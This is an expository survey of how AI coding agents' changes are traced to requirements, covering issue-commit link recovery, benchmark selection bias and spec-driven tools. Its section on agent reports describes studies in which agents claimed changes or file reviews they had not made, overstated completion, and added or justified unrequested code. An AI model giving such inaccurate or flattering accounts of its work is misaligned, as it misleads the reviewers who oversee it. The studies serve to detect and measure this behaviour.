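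If the auditor knows that 80% of all tasks were minor, they can easily correct the error by calculating the rates for minor and major tasks separately and weighting them 80 to 20. This gives 26% and 10% again. The correction works only if linked tasks resemble unlinked tasks of the same type. It will be incomplete if experienced developers also link more of their work, or write clearer requests for the agent.

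Treating each missing link as a fault is much worse than leaving those tasks out. In the second row, 500 tasks have no link and another 70 have real underreach, so underreach would appear to affect 57% of the tasks. The 500 unlinked commits would also look like orphans. Together with the 114 linked tasks that contain real overreach, they would make the overreach rate appear to be 61.4%. An auditor should record the unlinked tasks as "unknown" until someone restores the links, by hand or with software.

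### Agent benchmarks built from linked issues

SWE-bench, the source of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, depends on these links. It started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected the merged ones that resolved a linked issue and changed the tests. It then kept only those with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks, or about 2.5% of the pull requests.

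Each condition excludes some ordinary work. SWE-bench has no requests that developers discussed only by email, no small repairs without an issue and no fixes without tests. It also has no issues that developers closed without changing the code, such as the Jazz issues that other changes had already fixed. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* found that agents often edit the code even when an issue is already fixed. SWE-bench can't reveal this fault because every task in it requires a change.

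SWE-bench also inherits tangling. In the SymPy task described earlier, for example, the tests required fixes that the issue didn't mention. Like SWE-bench, *STORY2DIFF* depends on links between requests and pull requests, so its tasks are selected in a similar way.

Selection can also change which agent appears better. Suppose agent A solves 80% of minor tasks and 40% of major ones, while agent B solves 70% and 60%. On the full set of 800 minor and 200 major tasks, A leads 72% to 68%. On the sample of 320 minor and 180 major tasks, B leads 66.4% to 65.6%. The comparison is fair for that sample because both agents face the same tasks, but it would lead a team with mostly minor tasks to choose the wrong agent.

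The studies of Apache, Eclipse and Jazz measured bias in records of human bug fixes, so they don't show how much selection affects agents' scores. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. If the projects in SWE-bench had Apache's linking habits, the benchmark would contain too few severe bugs. But developers may be less likely to write tests for trivial fixes, in which case the test condition would remove many minor bugs.

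Measuring the effect would require a sample of unlinked work from the same projects. Maintainers could identify the fixes among their unlinked commits, as the Apache developer did, and reconstruct the original requests from emails and other records. They would have to avoid using the finished code to fill in details missing from the original requests, since that would make the unlinked tasks easier than they really were. Researchers could then write tests for those fixes and run the same agents on the linked and unlinked tasks.

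## How well can missing issue-commit links be recovered?

Developers leave many issue-commit links unrecorded. Across the six open-source projects in *Traceability in the Wild* (2018), an average of only 60% of commits were linked to an issue. Software can search for the missing links, and in the most realistic recent tests, the best tools' first suggestion was correct for 75% to 95% of issues. Those tests cover only issues with a recorded commit, so they don't show what the tools do with an issue that nobody resolved.

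### The evidence each tool uses

The oldest method is the search of commit messages described earlier. *ReLink* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) added three clues for commits without an issue number: how closely the message resembles the bug report, whether the person responsible for the bug also made the commit, and how close the commit was in time to comments on the bug. On three projects, ReLink found 78% of the links with 89% precision, while the older search found 64% with 91% precision.

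Wording helps little when a commit message is vague or empty. *LinkRank* (Kumar, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) describes how later tools also used the code. MLink (2012) compares the bug report with both the commit message and the changed source files. RCLinker (2015) generates a summary of each code change, adds it to the developer's message, and trains a classifier on the combined text and details such as dates and authors.

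DeepLink (2019) and EALink (2023) use neural networks to convert text and code into lists of numbers, as LiSSA does with requirements and files. In *EALink*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether each method could pick an issue's true commit out of 100 commits. EALink ranked the true commit first in 53.9% of cases, compared with 23.8% for plain word matching and 10.6% for DeepLink.

The newest tools use general-purpose language models, either to rank a short list of commits or to search the project's history.

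### How EasyLink finds a commit

*Back to the Basics* (Huang, Widyasari and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool called EasyLink. One of the paper's examples is an issue filed to request an upgrade to version 11 of the nb-javac component in NetBeans, a program for writing software.

1. **Collect the candidates.** EasyLink takes every commit from the year after someone opened the issue.
2. **Convert the text.** A small language model turns the issue's title and description into 384 numbers that represent their meaning. It does the same for each commit message.
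3. **Find the closest messages.** A vector database, which compares such lists quickly, returns the ten messages closest to the issue. In the example, the closest one was about an nb-javac file for version 12 of Java's development kit (similarity 0.707). The true fix, which mentioned nb-javac 11, came second (0.684).
4. **Rank them again.** GPT-4o reads the issue and the ten messages and puts them in order of relevance. It moved the version 11 commit to first place.

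This costs just under one cent per issue. But EasyLink uses only the commit messages, not the changed code. A commit whose message says it resolves an issue can rank first even if its code does something else, so an auditor still has to read the diff.

*LinkAnchor* (Akhavan, Hosseinpour and colleagues, 2025) lets the language model choose what to read. The model can call 20 functions, most of which fetch commits, diffs, code or issue comments, and it finishes by naming one commit or stopping without an answer. It named the right commit for 86.3% of issues on average in six Apache projects, and for 107 of 120 newer issues from six other projects.

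Issue comments sometimes identify the missing commit. In one of the paper's examples, a user had posted the commit's ID under the issue, much as Petrunia did for MariaDB. An auditor should use such a comment, but finding it doesn't show that the tool can recover a link when no one has posted the ID.

### Why older scores were too high

Some earlier tests used equal numbers of true and false links. According to Huang and colleagues, the test of a tool called Hybrid-Linker was one of them. Rostami Mazrae and colleagues reported 87.8% precision and 90.1% recall for the tool, which in a balanced test means it accepted about 12.5% of the false links. A real issue has far more wrong candidates, 1,530 on average in Huang and colleagues' data. At the same error rate, the tool would propose about 190 wrong commits per issue, and only about one in 200 of its proposed links would be correct.

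Other tests included only commits made within seven days of an event such as the issue's opening or closing. Huang and colleagues found that only 59% of issues had a fix within seven days of opening. A short window therefore excludes slower fixes, and it also gives the tool fewer wrong commits to choose from. If the window depends on the closing date, the tool can't use it for an issue that is still open.

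The seven-day window also caused errors in the data. Researchers often labeled unlinked commits within the window as false links, but Zhang and colleagues point out that some of these commits may be fixes whose links nobody recorded.

Their own test for EALink had a different weakness. It used 99 wrong commits for each true link, however busy the project was, and took all 99 from commits with recorded links to other issues. The test therefore included none of the unlinked commits that someone looking for missing links has to search.

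### A more realistic test

Huang and colleagues built a test from 9,319 issues in 20 projects. Every commit in the year after an issue opened was a candidate, whether or not it had a recorded link. About 97% of issues were fixed within that year. The average number of wrong candidates per issue ranged from 179 in Freemarker, a small project, to 6,097 in Apache Beam. The researchers removed issue numbers from the text so tools couldn't use them to find the links.

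A repeat of EALink's original test gave almost the same score, 53.7%. With 99 wrong commits per issue but all 20 projects, the score fell to 32.5%. With the full set of candidates, it fell to 14.4%.

| Method, realistic test | First suggestion correct (Hit@1) | A true commit in the first ten (Hit@10) |
|---|---|---|
| EALink | 14.4% | 30.8% |
| Word matching | 46.6% | 70.9% |
| Vector database alone | 61.6% | 83.4% |
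| EasyLink | 75.0% | 83.4% |

EALink easily beat word matching in its own paper but lost to it by a wide margin here. The choice of projects, or the way each team set up word matching, must explain part of the reversal. The larger number of candidates can't explain all of it, because word matching scored higher here than in the easier test.

### What the scores mean for an auditor

Hit@1 is the share of issues for which the tool's first suggested commit is correct. If an auditor accepted EasyLink's first suggestion for each of 1,000 issues, about 750 of the links would be right and 250 wrong.

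Hit@10 is the share of issues with at least one true commit among the first ten suggestions. An auditor who read all ten suggestions for each of 1,000 issues would read 10,000 commits and find a true one for about 834 issues. The lists for the other 166 or so would contain no true commit. EasyLink and the vector database have the same Hit@10 because GPT-4o only reorders the ten suggestions.

EasyLink's precision@10, the share of its first ten suggestions that are true commits, is 10.1%, but an issue with only one true commit can't score above 10%. Recall@10 is more useful for a full trace because it measures the share of an issue's true commits that appear in the first ten suggestions. EasyLink averages 78.8%. Mean reciprocal rank measures how high the first true commit appears in the list. An issue scores 1 if that commit is first, 1/2 if it is second and 1/3 if it is third, and EasyLink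 averages 0.785.

These measures all assume a commit exists to be found. About a third of the issues in the sample of unlinked Jazz issues described earlier were wiki edits, questions or invalid reports. EasyLink would still rank some commit first for each. It would do the same for a request that an agent never carried out, and the false link would make the request look finished. LinkAnchor can give up, but its tests used only issues with a known commit, so they don't show whether it gives up when it should.

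### Older tools in the new setting

Morgan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Think Harder and Don't Overlook Your Options*, repeated the realistic test on most of Huang and colleagues' projects and on two other data sets. In the two other data sets, the one-year window contained only 91.6% and 94.1% of the true links. Adding the 30 days before and after an issue's closing date raised the share to about 97% in all three data sets. An auditor can use this wider window only for closed issues, because open issues have no closing date.

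The researchers chose 20 candidates per issue by matching words and comparing meanings, then ranked the same 20 with several methods. The table shows Hit@1 for four of these methods.

| Ranking method | Huang and colleagues' projects | BTLink data, 14 projects | New data, 10 Apache projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCLinker | 84.2% | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.2% | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.2% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
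| Hybrid-Linker | 8.7% | 20.1% | 16.2% |

RCLinker, a tool from 2015, did about as well as GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1 was given only the issue's text and the commit messages, while RCLinker was trained on recorded links and could use dates, authors and files. A language model given those details might do better. GPT-5.1 also needs no training, which is useful for a project with few recorded links. Ranking commits for all 41,203 test issues cost about $128.

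Scores near 95% may be close to the highest possible on these data. Morgan and colleagues checked 400 of the recorded links in the new Apache data by hand and found that 13 were wrong, so even a perfect tool would appear to get about 3% of the recorded links wrong.

### When several commits resolve one issue

LinkAnchor returns only the last commit that resolves an issue, because that commit completes the work, but an earlier commit can contain most of the fix. For example, a user of the programming language Julia reported that a function gave the wrong product for complex vectors. A developer corrected it in a commit with a detailed message, then made a small second commit with the message "missed a couple of unstaged changes". Akhavan and colleagues treat the second commit as the true link and the first as false. An auditor who recorded only the second would miss the main correction, and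 the first would look like unrequested work.

In Huang and colleagues' data, 17% of issues had more than one fixing commit. The share was 58% in Kumar and colleagues' data for LinkRank, a tool designed for such issues, but they chose projects partly because those projects had many such issues.

LinkRank scores each candidate commit on 17 features, including similarity of wording and meaning, the time since the issue opened, the size of the change, and whether the commit changes files that the issue mentions. It selects the commit with the highest score, removes it from the list, rescales the remaining scores and repeats. It is meant to stop when the best remaining score falls below a threshold. As the paper describes it, however, rescaling always gives the best remaining commit a score of 1, so the selection would never stop. The program that produced the results presumably works differently.

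The main result is an F1 score for each issue's set of commits, averaged over issues. If four commits resolved an issue and the tool proposes three, two of them correct, precision is 67%, recall is 50% and F1 is 57%. LinkRank's average in the results tables is 73.2% when it is given the number of commits to find and 65.9% when it is not. (The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures, 74.5% and 68.8%.) An auditor doesn't know the number in advance, so the lower score is the relevant one. An adapted version of LinkAnchor scored 59.1%, but it used a different model from the original and was given at most 80 candidates per issue.

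Even 65.9% may be optimistic, because Kumar and colleagues selected candidates using the dates of the true commits, which an auditor wouldn't know. Each list of candidates covered the period from a year before the earliest true commit to a year after the latest.

The results support RCLinker's use of evidence beyond the text. On the PyTorch project, LinkRank scored 76.4% with all its features and 49.8% without the ones for time, files and size.

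### Do recovered links remove the bias?

Recovered links can make a biased sample more representative if the tool finds all kinds of links about equally well. In the earlier invented example, where most of the missing links belonged to minor tasks, the linked tasks had an overreach rate of 22.8% instead of the true 26.0%. If a tool correctly recovered 75% of the missing links for both minor and major tasks, the overreach estimate would rise to 25.5%. The underreach estimate would fall from 14.0% to 10.6%, close to the true 10.0%.

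Tools probably don't recover links evenly, since clear commit messages are easier to match than vague ones. Suppose that half of 1,000 commits have clear messages and half have vague ones, that 10% of the clear commits and 30% of the vague ones contain overreach, and that developers recorded half of the links in each group. The recorded links give the correct overall rate, 20%. If a tool then recovers 90% of the missing links for clear commits but only 30% for vague ones, the estimate drops to 18.1%, because clear commits are now overrepresented in the sample.

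Other clues can distort the sample too. A tool that relies on dates will tend to find quick fixes and miss slow ones. A tool that relies on authorship will work best for people who are active in the issue tracker. Experienced people had closed a disproportionate share of the linked bugs in most of the projects Bird and colleagues studied, so relying on authorship might increase that bias.

There is little direct evidence on how large these effects are. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that defect predictions were significantly more accurate with ReLink's links than with links from the older search. This improvement could come from more data rather than a less biased sample.

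The newer tests can't show how well missing links can be recovered, because they only test links that somebody recorded. Developers who remember to type an issue number may also write clearer commit messages, in which case the forgotten links would be harder to recover than the test links. The Apache commits that a core developer annotated for *The Missing Links* would make a better test, since they include fixes that nobody had linked.

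Until someone runs such a test, auditors can check their own projects by manually tracing a random sample of the commits that are still unlinked and comparing their overreach rate with that of the recovered commits. A large difference would mean that the tool has skewed the sample of linked commits. Auditors can make this comparison only if they have labeled each link as recorded or recovered.

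## Can links be recorded while the agent works?

An agent that is still making a change has the request in its context, so it could record a trace link immediately instead of leaving software to recover it later. The links would still need updating whenever someone adds, modifies or reorganizes code, as *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* notes. Each link is also only the agent's claim about its own work, and the claim may be wrong.

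Three systems described in 2026 record links while the agent works. Links can also come from the report that agents already write when they finish.

### ReqToCode: requirements as code elements

Some developers mark code with comments such as "implements R1". If someone misspells the identifier or deletes the requirement, the comment stays in place and produces no warning. *ReqToCode* replaces the comment with something a compiler can check.

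A program reads the requirements from the team's tracker and generates a named code element for each one, including its title and status. The developer or agent writing the code then refers to that element in the implementation and in the tests. In the paper's example, requirement SWR-101 is that a car's software must reject sensor readings outside a set range. The developer puts `trace(SWR_101)` in the code that rejects them and `verifiesRequirement(SWR_101)` in the test. If the team has no requirement SWR-101, neither piece of code compiles.

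When the team withdraws a requirement, the program marks its element as deprecated, and the compiler warns about each remaining reference. After a grace period, the program deletes the element, and any code that still refers to it stops compiling. The program also compares dates to find requirements that have changed since the last commit to their code. Someone should then check that the code still satisfies them.

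Listing the elements that nothing refers to gives a forward trace at any commit. In the export task, the list would probably include R4, the missing exit code. R2, the CSV constraint, has no code of its own, so a test would have to refer to it.

The backward trace is much weaker. The compiler rejects a reference to a requirement that doesn't exist, but it accepts code with no reference, so the retry loop in H8 would compile. The paper acknowledges that the system can't detect a missing reference, although a later passage wrongly says that code without a valid reference fails to build.

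The paper argues for this design without testing it. Its only evidence is that Ariadne, a working version of the system, traces its own requirements. This shows that someone can use the method on a real project, but not how many of the references are right or whether agents add them reliably. Ariadne generates elements for Java, C and C++. Languages that don't check names before a program runs may need extra tools.

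### TraceDev: a graph from requirements to code

*TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses five agents to turn a use case into a program. One rewrites the use case in a standard form, and three others design the program, write the code and test it. The last, a validator, maintains a graph of links.

The graph connects requirements to design elements and design elements to code files. Each step or condition in the use case is a separate requirement. A language model looks for the part of the design that represents each requirement, such as a class or a method. A parser, which reads the structure of code without running it, then looks for a matching definition or call in the code. When links are missing, the validator reports them to the designer or the developer, and they have up to three rounds to make repairs.

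For example, one use case in eTour, the tourism system, lets an agency edit a cultural site's record only after logging in. ChatDev, an earlier multi-agent system, left the login condition out of its code. In TraceDev, a condition with no matching design element would appear as a missing link.

Chen and colleagues compared TraceDev with ChatDev and another multi-agent system, MetaGPT, on 125 use cases from eTour and SMOS, an education system. A language model wrote tests from the use cases and the original code, and the researchers kept the 2,141 tests that the original code passed. The table shows the share of tests that each system's code passed.

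| Use cases and model | TraceDev | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| eTour, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.6% | 23.4% | 18.7% |
| SMOS, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 24.7% | 12.9% |
| eTour, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 16.5% | 20.0% |
| SMOS, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.8% | 16.8% | 16.0% |

The graph accounts for only part of this lead. The researchers repeated the eTour experiment with DeepSeek-V3.2, removing one agent at a time. Without the validator, the share of tested functions that a model judge could find in the code fell from 54.8% to 39.9%. Without the tester, the share of tests passed fell from 47.2% to 13.9%. Removing the validator also removes its rounds of feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the links from that of an extra review.

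Chen and colleagues didn't measure how many links were correct. They warn that a wrong link may cause unnecessary changes. A wrong link can also hide a gap, because the validator only looks for missing links. A method with the right name and an empty body might well pass the parser's check.

The validator also doesn't check for code that no requirement justifies. TraceDev wrote 12 to 15 files per use case, versus about three to six for the other systems, and the researchers treat the larger programs as more complete. Some of that code may be unrequested, but the graph couldn't show this reliably because it links whole files, and one file can contain both requested and unrequested functions.

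### RepoTrace: predicting the target before each edit

Users often give an agent one request after another, and later work can break what the agent built earlier. *RepoTrace* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by linking each new request to code before the agent edits anything.

A program first maps the references between files. A language model then reads the new request, a summary of the map and notes on earlier requests. It predicts which files and functions the agent will need to change and which earlier work the change might affect. The program adds the prediction to the agent's prompt and saves it for the next round.

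Because the link exists before the change, it can't have been made up afterwards to justify it. But the link is only a prediction, and Liu and colleagues state that the saved records don't certify that the agent completed a requirement. The system also doesn't check the finished edit against the prediction. A reviewer could do that, and treat changes in files it didn't predict as possible orphans.

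The researchers tested RepoTrace on EvoCode-Bench, which has 26 tasks with 227 rounds of requests. An agent passes a round only if its code passes every test for the current request and for any earlier requests still in force. The table gives the average share of rounds passed.

| Model | Without RepoTrace | With RepoTrace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.1% | 36.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 16.2% | 36.2% |
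| MiniMax-M3 | 23.4% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 11.9% | 11.4% |

The DeepSeek results come from an agent called Terminus-2, where RepoTrace raised the share of earlier rounds' tests that still passed from 57.1% to 89.5%. With Claude Code running the same model, RepoTrace raised the share of rounds passed from 44.7% to 54.9%. Claude Code passed a larger share of rounds without RepoTrace than Terminus-2 did with it.

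It isn't clear how much the predictions contributed, because the text RepoTrace adds to the prompt also includes instructions to preserve earlier behavior, leave unrelated components alone and check the work afterwards. Liu and colleagues don't report testing those instructions on their own.

Their main example raises the same doubt. In the seventh round of a task, an agent had to add a `critical` command to a tool. Without RepoTrace, the agent disconnected the previous round's `schedule` command, and with RepoTrace it kept both commands working. But the map for that round listed 13 files and no references between them, so it didn't show what depended on the files to be changed. If RepoTrace made the difference, it was through the predicted files, the notes on earlier rounds or the instructions.

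The paper also reports that, in failed rounds after the first, 55% of the source files that agents edited were files the reference solution didn't change. A different solution may properly use different files, so this figure doesn't measure overreach. It also doesn't show that editing other files caused the failures, because the paper gives no figure for successful rounds.

### A valid link to the wrong requirement

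An agent can attach a valid identifier to an unrelated change. If the export tool used ReqToCode, for example, the agent could put `trace(R4)` in its retry loop. R4 exists, so the code would compile, and the false link would hide both the missing exit code and the unrequested loop.

Recovery software might propose the same link, but a reviewer would know it was a guess. A reference that compiles looks more reliable than it is, because the compiler checks only that the requirement exists, not that the code is related to it.

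Requiring a reference for every change could make the problem worse. An agent that added something unrequested would have to cite a requirement to get its code to compile, and it might choose the nearest one. Letting the agent record "no requirement" would be better, because it would bring the change to the developer's attention. Even then, agents may find reasons for work that nobody needed. In the self-audit described earlier, models had to justify every hunk and still kept almost two thirds of the unneeded code.

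*ReqToCode* suggests, but doesn't test, having a language model judge whether each recorded link is plausible. Judging a link should be easier than recovering one, because the model compares one requirement with one piece of code instead of searching the whole system.

A test can settle some cases. If the agent links the retry loop to R4, the reviewer can run the earlier check of R4 with and without the loop. That check, an export to a folder without write permission, fails both times, so the loop does nothing to meet R4. This wouldn't work for help text or other changes that tests seldom cover.

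### Pull request descriptions as a trace

Agents already write a rough trace when they finish a task and describe what they did and often why. This description hides underreach if the agent claims a change it didn't make, and can hide overreach if the agent leaves out one it did.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents. They calculated a similarity score from three parts, each between 0 and 1:

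- Similarity = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The file-type part checks whether the agent changed the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests. The task-type part checks whether the description's wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. A score below 0.61 counts as a high mismatch, so a description that gets zero for file types is always a high mismatch because the other two parts add up to at most 0.6.

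By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a high mismatch, and the rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. But in a sample of 600 that two researchers labeled by hand, the score found only 55% of the mismatched descriptions, and 26% of those it flagged were false alarms. It would probably miss a description of the export task that claimed the exit code was implemented when it was missing, because one false sentence needn't affect the length, the file types or the task type.

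The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions into eight types. Of these descriptions, 45.4% claimed changes the agent hadn't made, 22.0% understated the scope of the work, and 18.8% contained placeholder or generic text.

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a high mismatch, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Those they merged took 3.5 times as long on average (55.8 hours, compared with 16.0). Mismatches were still linked to these outcomes after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But the descriptions may not have caused the rejections. The paper advises reviewers to check first that the diff isn't empty, and maintainers would reject an empty pull request whatever its description.

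The merge times are based on only 115 merged pull requests with a high mismatch, 77 of them from OpenAI's Codex. For three of the five agents, the mismatched pull requests merged faster on average, but those three agents had only 14 of them in total.

People's descriptions of code changes aren't clearly better than agents'. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared samples of 647 agent pull requests and 571 human ones, mostly from the first half of 2025. To score commit messages, they had a model write a message from each diff and measured how close the real message was to it in meaning. Agents scored 0.72 and people 0.68. For whole pull requests, they compared the description with the commit messages, and agents scored 0.86 and people 0.88.

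Neither score measures accuracy. "Returns a non-zero exit code" and "returns a zero exit code" are similar sentences with opposite meanings. The score for whole pull requests doesn't use the code, so an agent that makes the same false claim in its commit message and description could score very well.

### How often agents overclaim

Checking each claim separately gives a much higher error rate than Gong and colleagues' 1.7%. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the logs of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2%). The rate is higher partly because one such claim is enough to count a report, and partly because logs can reveal false claims that a diff can't, such as a claim about a test run.

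The researchers also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One developer asked for dropdown menus for choosing a domain. The agent updated one form and, after the build passed, reported "All changes are in place", but separate controls on the same page still used text boxes. The form had really been changed and was correctly linked to the request, so only a check of the whole requirement would have shown that the work was incomplete.

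Agents also overclaim about how much they have read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files. The agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding and none involved changing code, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary coding, but they do suggest caution when an agent says it has applied a rule everywhere in a project.

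Agents' admissions of failure appear to be more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, found that the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure. One agent said the final version of its program produced the required reports in both development cases, but it had never run the file it delivered.

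Reports also leave out most of what an agent does. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 real sessions and found that the final report referred to about one action in eleven. Many of the missing actions were presumably file reads and searches that reviewers don't need to know about, so this doesn't show how many changes went unmentioned. More important for tracing, the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. This comparison is coarse, because it used only six broad types of action and the typical report contained just four claims. Still, a reviewer shouldn't treat agreement between a plan and a report as evidence that the agent followed the plan.

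### Checking the account against the record

Software can check many of these claims, but its accuracy varies greatly. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the log, guided by the types of error they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, those figures fell to 60% and 79%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had much less success with an older, smaller model. On a sample of 99 claims, it marked 67% as supported by the log, while a person reading the same logs found support for 36%. They drew no conclusions from the model's labels.

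An agent's account is easier to check if it is a matrix. In the export task, the developer could ask the agent to list the hunks for each requirement and give a requirement or "none" for each hunk. A program could then confirm that every identifier exists and that the list includes every hunk in the diff, much as *SWE-Chain* checked its model's labels. If the agent answered honestly, R4 would have no hunks and H8 would have no requirement. If it linked H8 to R4 instead, the check would still pass, and a reviewer would have to read the retry loop to see that it never sets an exit code.

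## How do spec-driven workflows connect requirements, tasks and code?

In spec-driven development, an agent builds from a written specification, a plan and a task list instead of from a chat, so a reviewer can trace the code to documents that existed before it. Three widely used tools, GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and Fission AI's OpenSpec, link requirements to tasks in different ways. The links in the files they create usually end at a task or a file name, so someone still has to connect individual code changes to requirements.

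### One feature from request to check

Suppose the developer in the export task uses Spec Kit for the same four requirements: the `--json` option (R1), unchanged CSV output (R2), the help text (R3) and the exit code (R4). The developer types a series of commands. According to GitHub, each phase produces a text file that the agent uses in the next.

1. The agent writes a constitution, a list of principles for the whole project. This happens once per project.
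2. The developer describes the feature, and the agent expands the description into `spec.md`. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) advises developers to concentrate on what they want and why, not on technical details. Another command has the agent ask about gaps, such as whether the JSON file should hold one list or one record per line.
3. The agent writes `plan.md`, which sets out the technical approach.
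4. The agent breaks the plan into `tasks.md`.
5. The agent compares the three files and reports any problems without changing anything.
6. The agent writes the code, task by task.
7. The agent looks for remaining gaps and may add tasks to close them. GitHub's *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project* tells developers to repeat the last two steps until the feature is complete.

The comparison before coding traces in both directions, but only between requirements and tasks. Its prompt, *speckit analyze*, has the agent flag requirements with no task and tasks with no requirement or user story. If the task list left out the exit code, the developer could find out before the agent wrote any code. The check would miss the retry loop in H8 if the agent thought of it while coding, because the loop would not have been on the task list. The search for gaps after coding is a forward trace, so it should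 find a missing exit code, but it doesn't reveal additions.

According to Plannotator, a tool for reviewing agents' plans, Spec Kit gives each requirement an identifier. Tasks have their own identifiers, and the template reproduced by Mintlify, a documentation host, adds a user-story label and exact file paths. A task might read "T004 [US1] Write records as JSON in export.py". The label refers to a story, which can cover several requirements. If all four requirements of the export task belong to one story, that story will have many tasks even if none concerns the exit code.

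The file paths help with the backward trace. No task would name the file that handles uploads, so H8 would stand out. The changed CSV dates in H7 might be missed, because they could be in the same file as the JSON code.

### Where the links stop in Kiro and OpenSpec

Kiro also divides a feature into three files, for requirements, design and tasks. It writes requirements in a fixed pattern, so R4 would become "WHEN the export command cannot write the file THE SYSTEM SHALL return a non-zero exit code". Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow* describes such requirements as traceable through implementation, but the requirements in its examples aren't numbered, and its description of the task file doesn't mention references to requirements.

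The files Kiro generates may contain more traceability than this documentation describes. Birgitta Böckeler of the consultancy Thoughtworks compared three tools in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (2025) and wrote that Kiro's tasks trace back to requirement numbers. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues interviewed a developer who got requirements traceability from Kiro.

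For bug fixes, Kiro replaces the requirements file with one that covers current, expected and unchanged behavior. A constraint such as R2 goes in the section on unchanged behavior. Kiro also has a quick mode that generates all three files without asking for approval, so a reviewer may be tracing code to text that no person has read.

In Fission-AI's *OpenSpec*, each change gets a folder with a proposal, specifications, a design and a task list. Version 1.1.1 identifies each requirement by name, and each must have at least one scenario, such as what happens when a user exports without `--json`. Tasks have numbers such as 2.1, but the format has no field linking a task to a requirement. The agent ticks a box when it finishes a task, so a ticked box shows only that the agent reported the task as complete.

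When a change is complete, OpenSpec merges its requirements into a lasting description of the system. An agent that modifies a requirement must first copy its full text. Fission-AI warns that copying only part of it loses detail when the change is archived. A requirement could therefore disappear from the lasting description without anyone deciding to drop it.

| | Spec Kit | Kiro | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
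| Main files | `spec.md`, `plan.md`, `tasks.md` | `requirements.md`, `design.md`, `tasks.md` | `proposal.md`, one or more `spec.md` files, `tasks.md`, sometimes `design.md` |
| Requirement identifier | ID | Number, according to Böckeler; none in the documentation's examples | Name |
| What a task cites | User story and file path | Requirement number, according to Böckeler | No required reference |
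| Check of finished code | Search for remaining gaps | Optional tests derived from requirements | Optional `verify` command |

OpenSpec's task lists often name code files anyway. Agarwal and colleagues collected 435,401 such references and recorded whether each task was ticked and whether the file existed. They released the data but didn't report how often a ticked task named a missing file. Even when the file exists, the reference doesn't show that the task changed it.

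Pull requests can also link specifications to code. Of 5,979 pull requests that touched a specification, 81.2% also changed code. This link is as coarse as a commit marked "Fixes #41", and the changed code may not relate to the specification.

### Three levels of commitment

An auditor's options depend on what happens to the specification after the code is written. Böckeler distinguished three levels of commitment to the specification, and *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) defines them in more detail.

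In spec-first development, the team writes the specification before the code and may then discard it. If someone committed the specification to version control, an auditor can still trace the original change to it. Later changes have no requirement to trace to, so a backward trace of the current code would list a lot of legitimate work as orphans.

In spec-anchored development, the team updates the specification whenever the behavior changes, and tests derived from the specification help keep it aligned with the behavior. An auditor can then trace current code to current requirements. But to judge a particular change, the auditor needs the version the developer approved before the work began. If the agent changed the CSV dates and then edited the specification to match, the latest version would make H7 look requested.

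In spec-as-source development, people edit only the specification, and software regenerates the code from it. Carmakers already work this way with some control algorithms, which engineers model in Simulink and convert to C code that nobody edits by hand. Piskala argues that this prevents the specification and the code from diverging. The argument is weaker for language models because, as Piskala acknowledges, they can produce different code from the same specification. An agent could still add a retry loop that the specification doesn't mention, and an auditor would have to trace the code again after each regeneration.

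GitHub's *Spec Kit* describes specifications as "directly generating working implementations", which sounds like the third level. But GitHub lets teams choose whether to keep a specification as a historical record, maintain it as a living document, or revise it based on discoveries made in the code. With the last option, an auditor needs to know which requirements someone added after seeing the code.

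### What developers actually write and maintain

Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built spec-driven tools, and analyzed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments. They also collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories. Almost all the files date from 2025 or later. The number of repositories overstates adoption by developers, because a single app generator created 13,749 of them and only 923 have 100 stars or more. The researchers selected 266 active repositories with at least ten stars for closer study.

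The researchers used a language model to assess 1,000 specifications from these repositories. After weighting the results, they estimated that 77.6% contain implementation detail and that 58.2% have a section or more of it. Three quarters of the specifications with such detail name specific classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions. The guidance for both OpenSpec and Spec Kit is to put this detail in the design or plan, not the specification.

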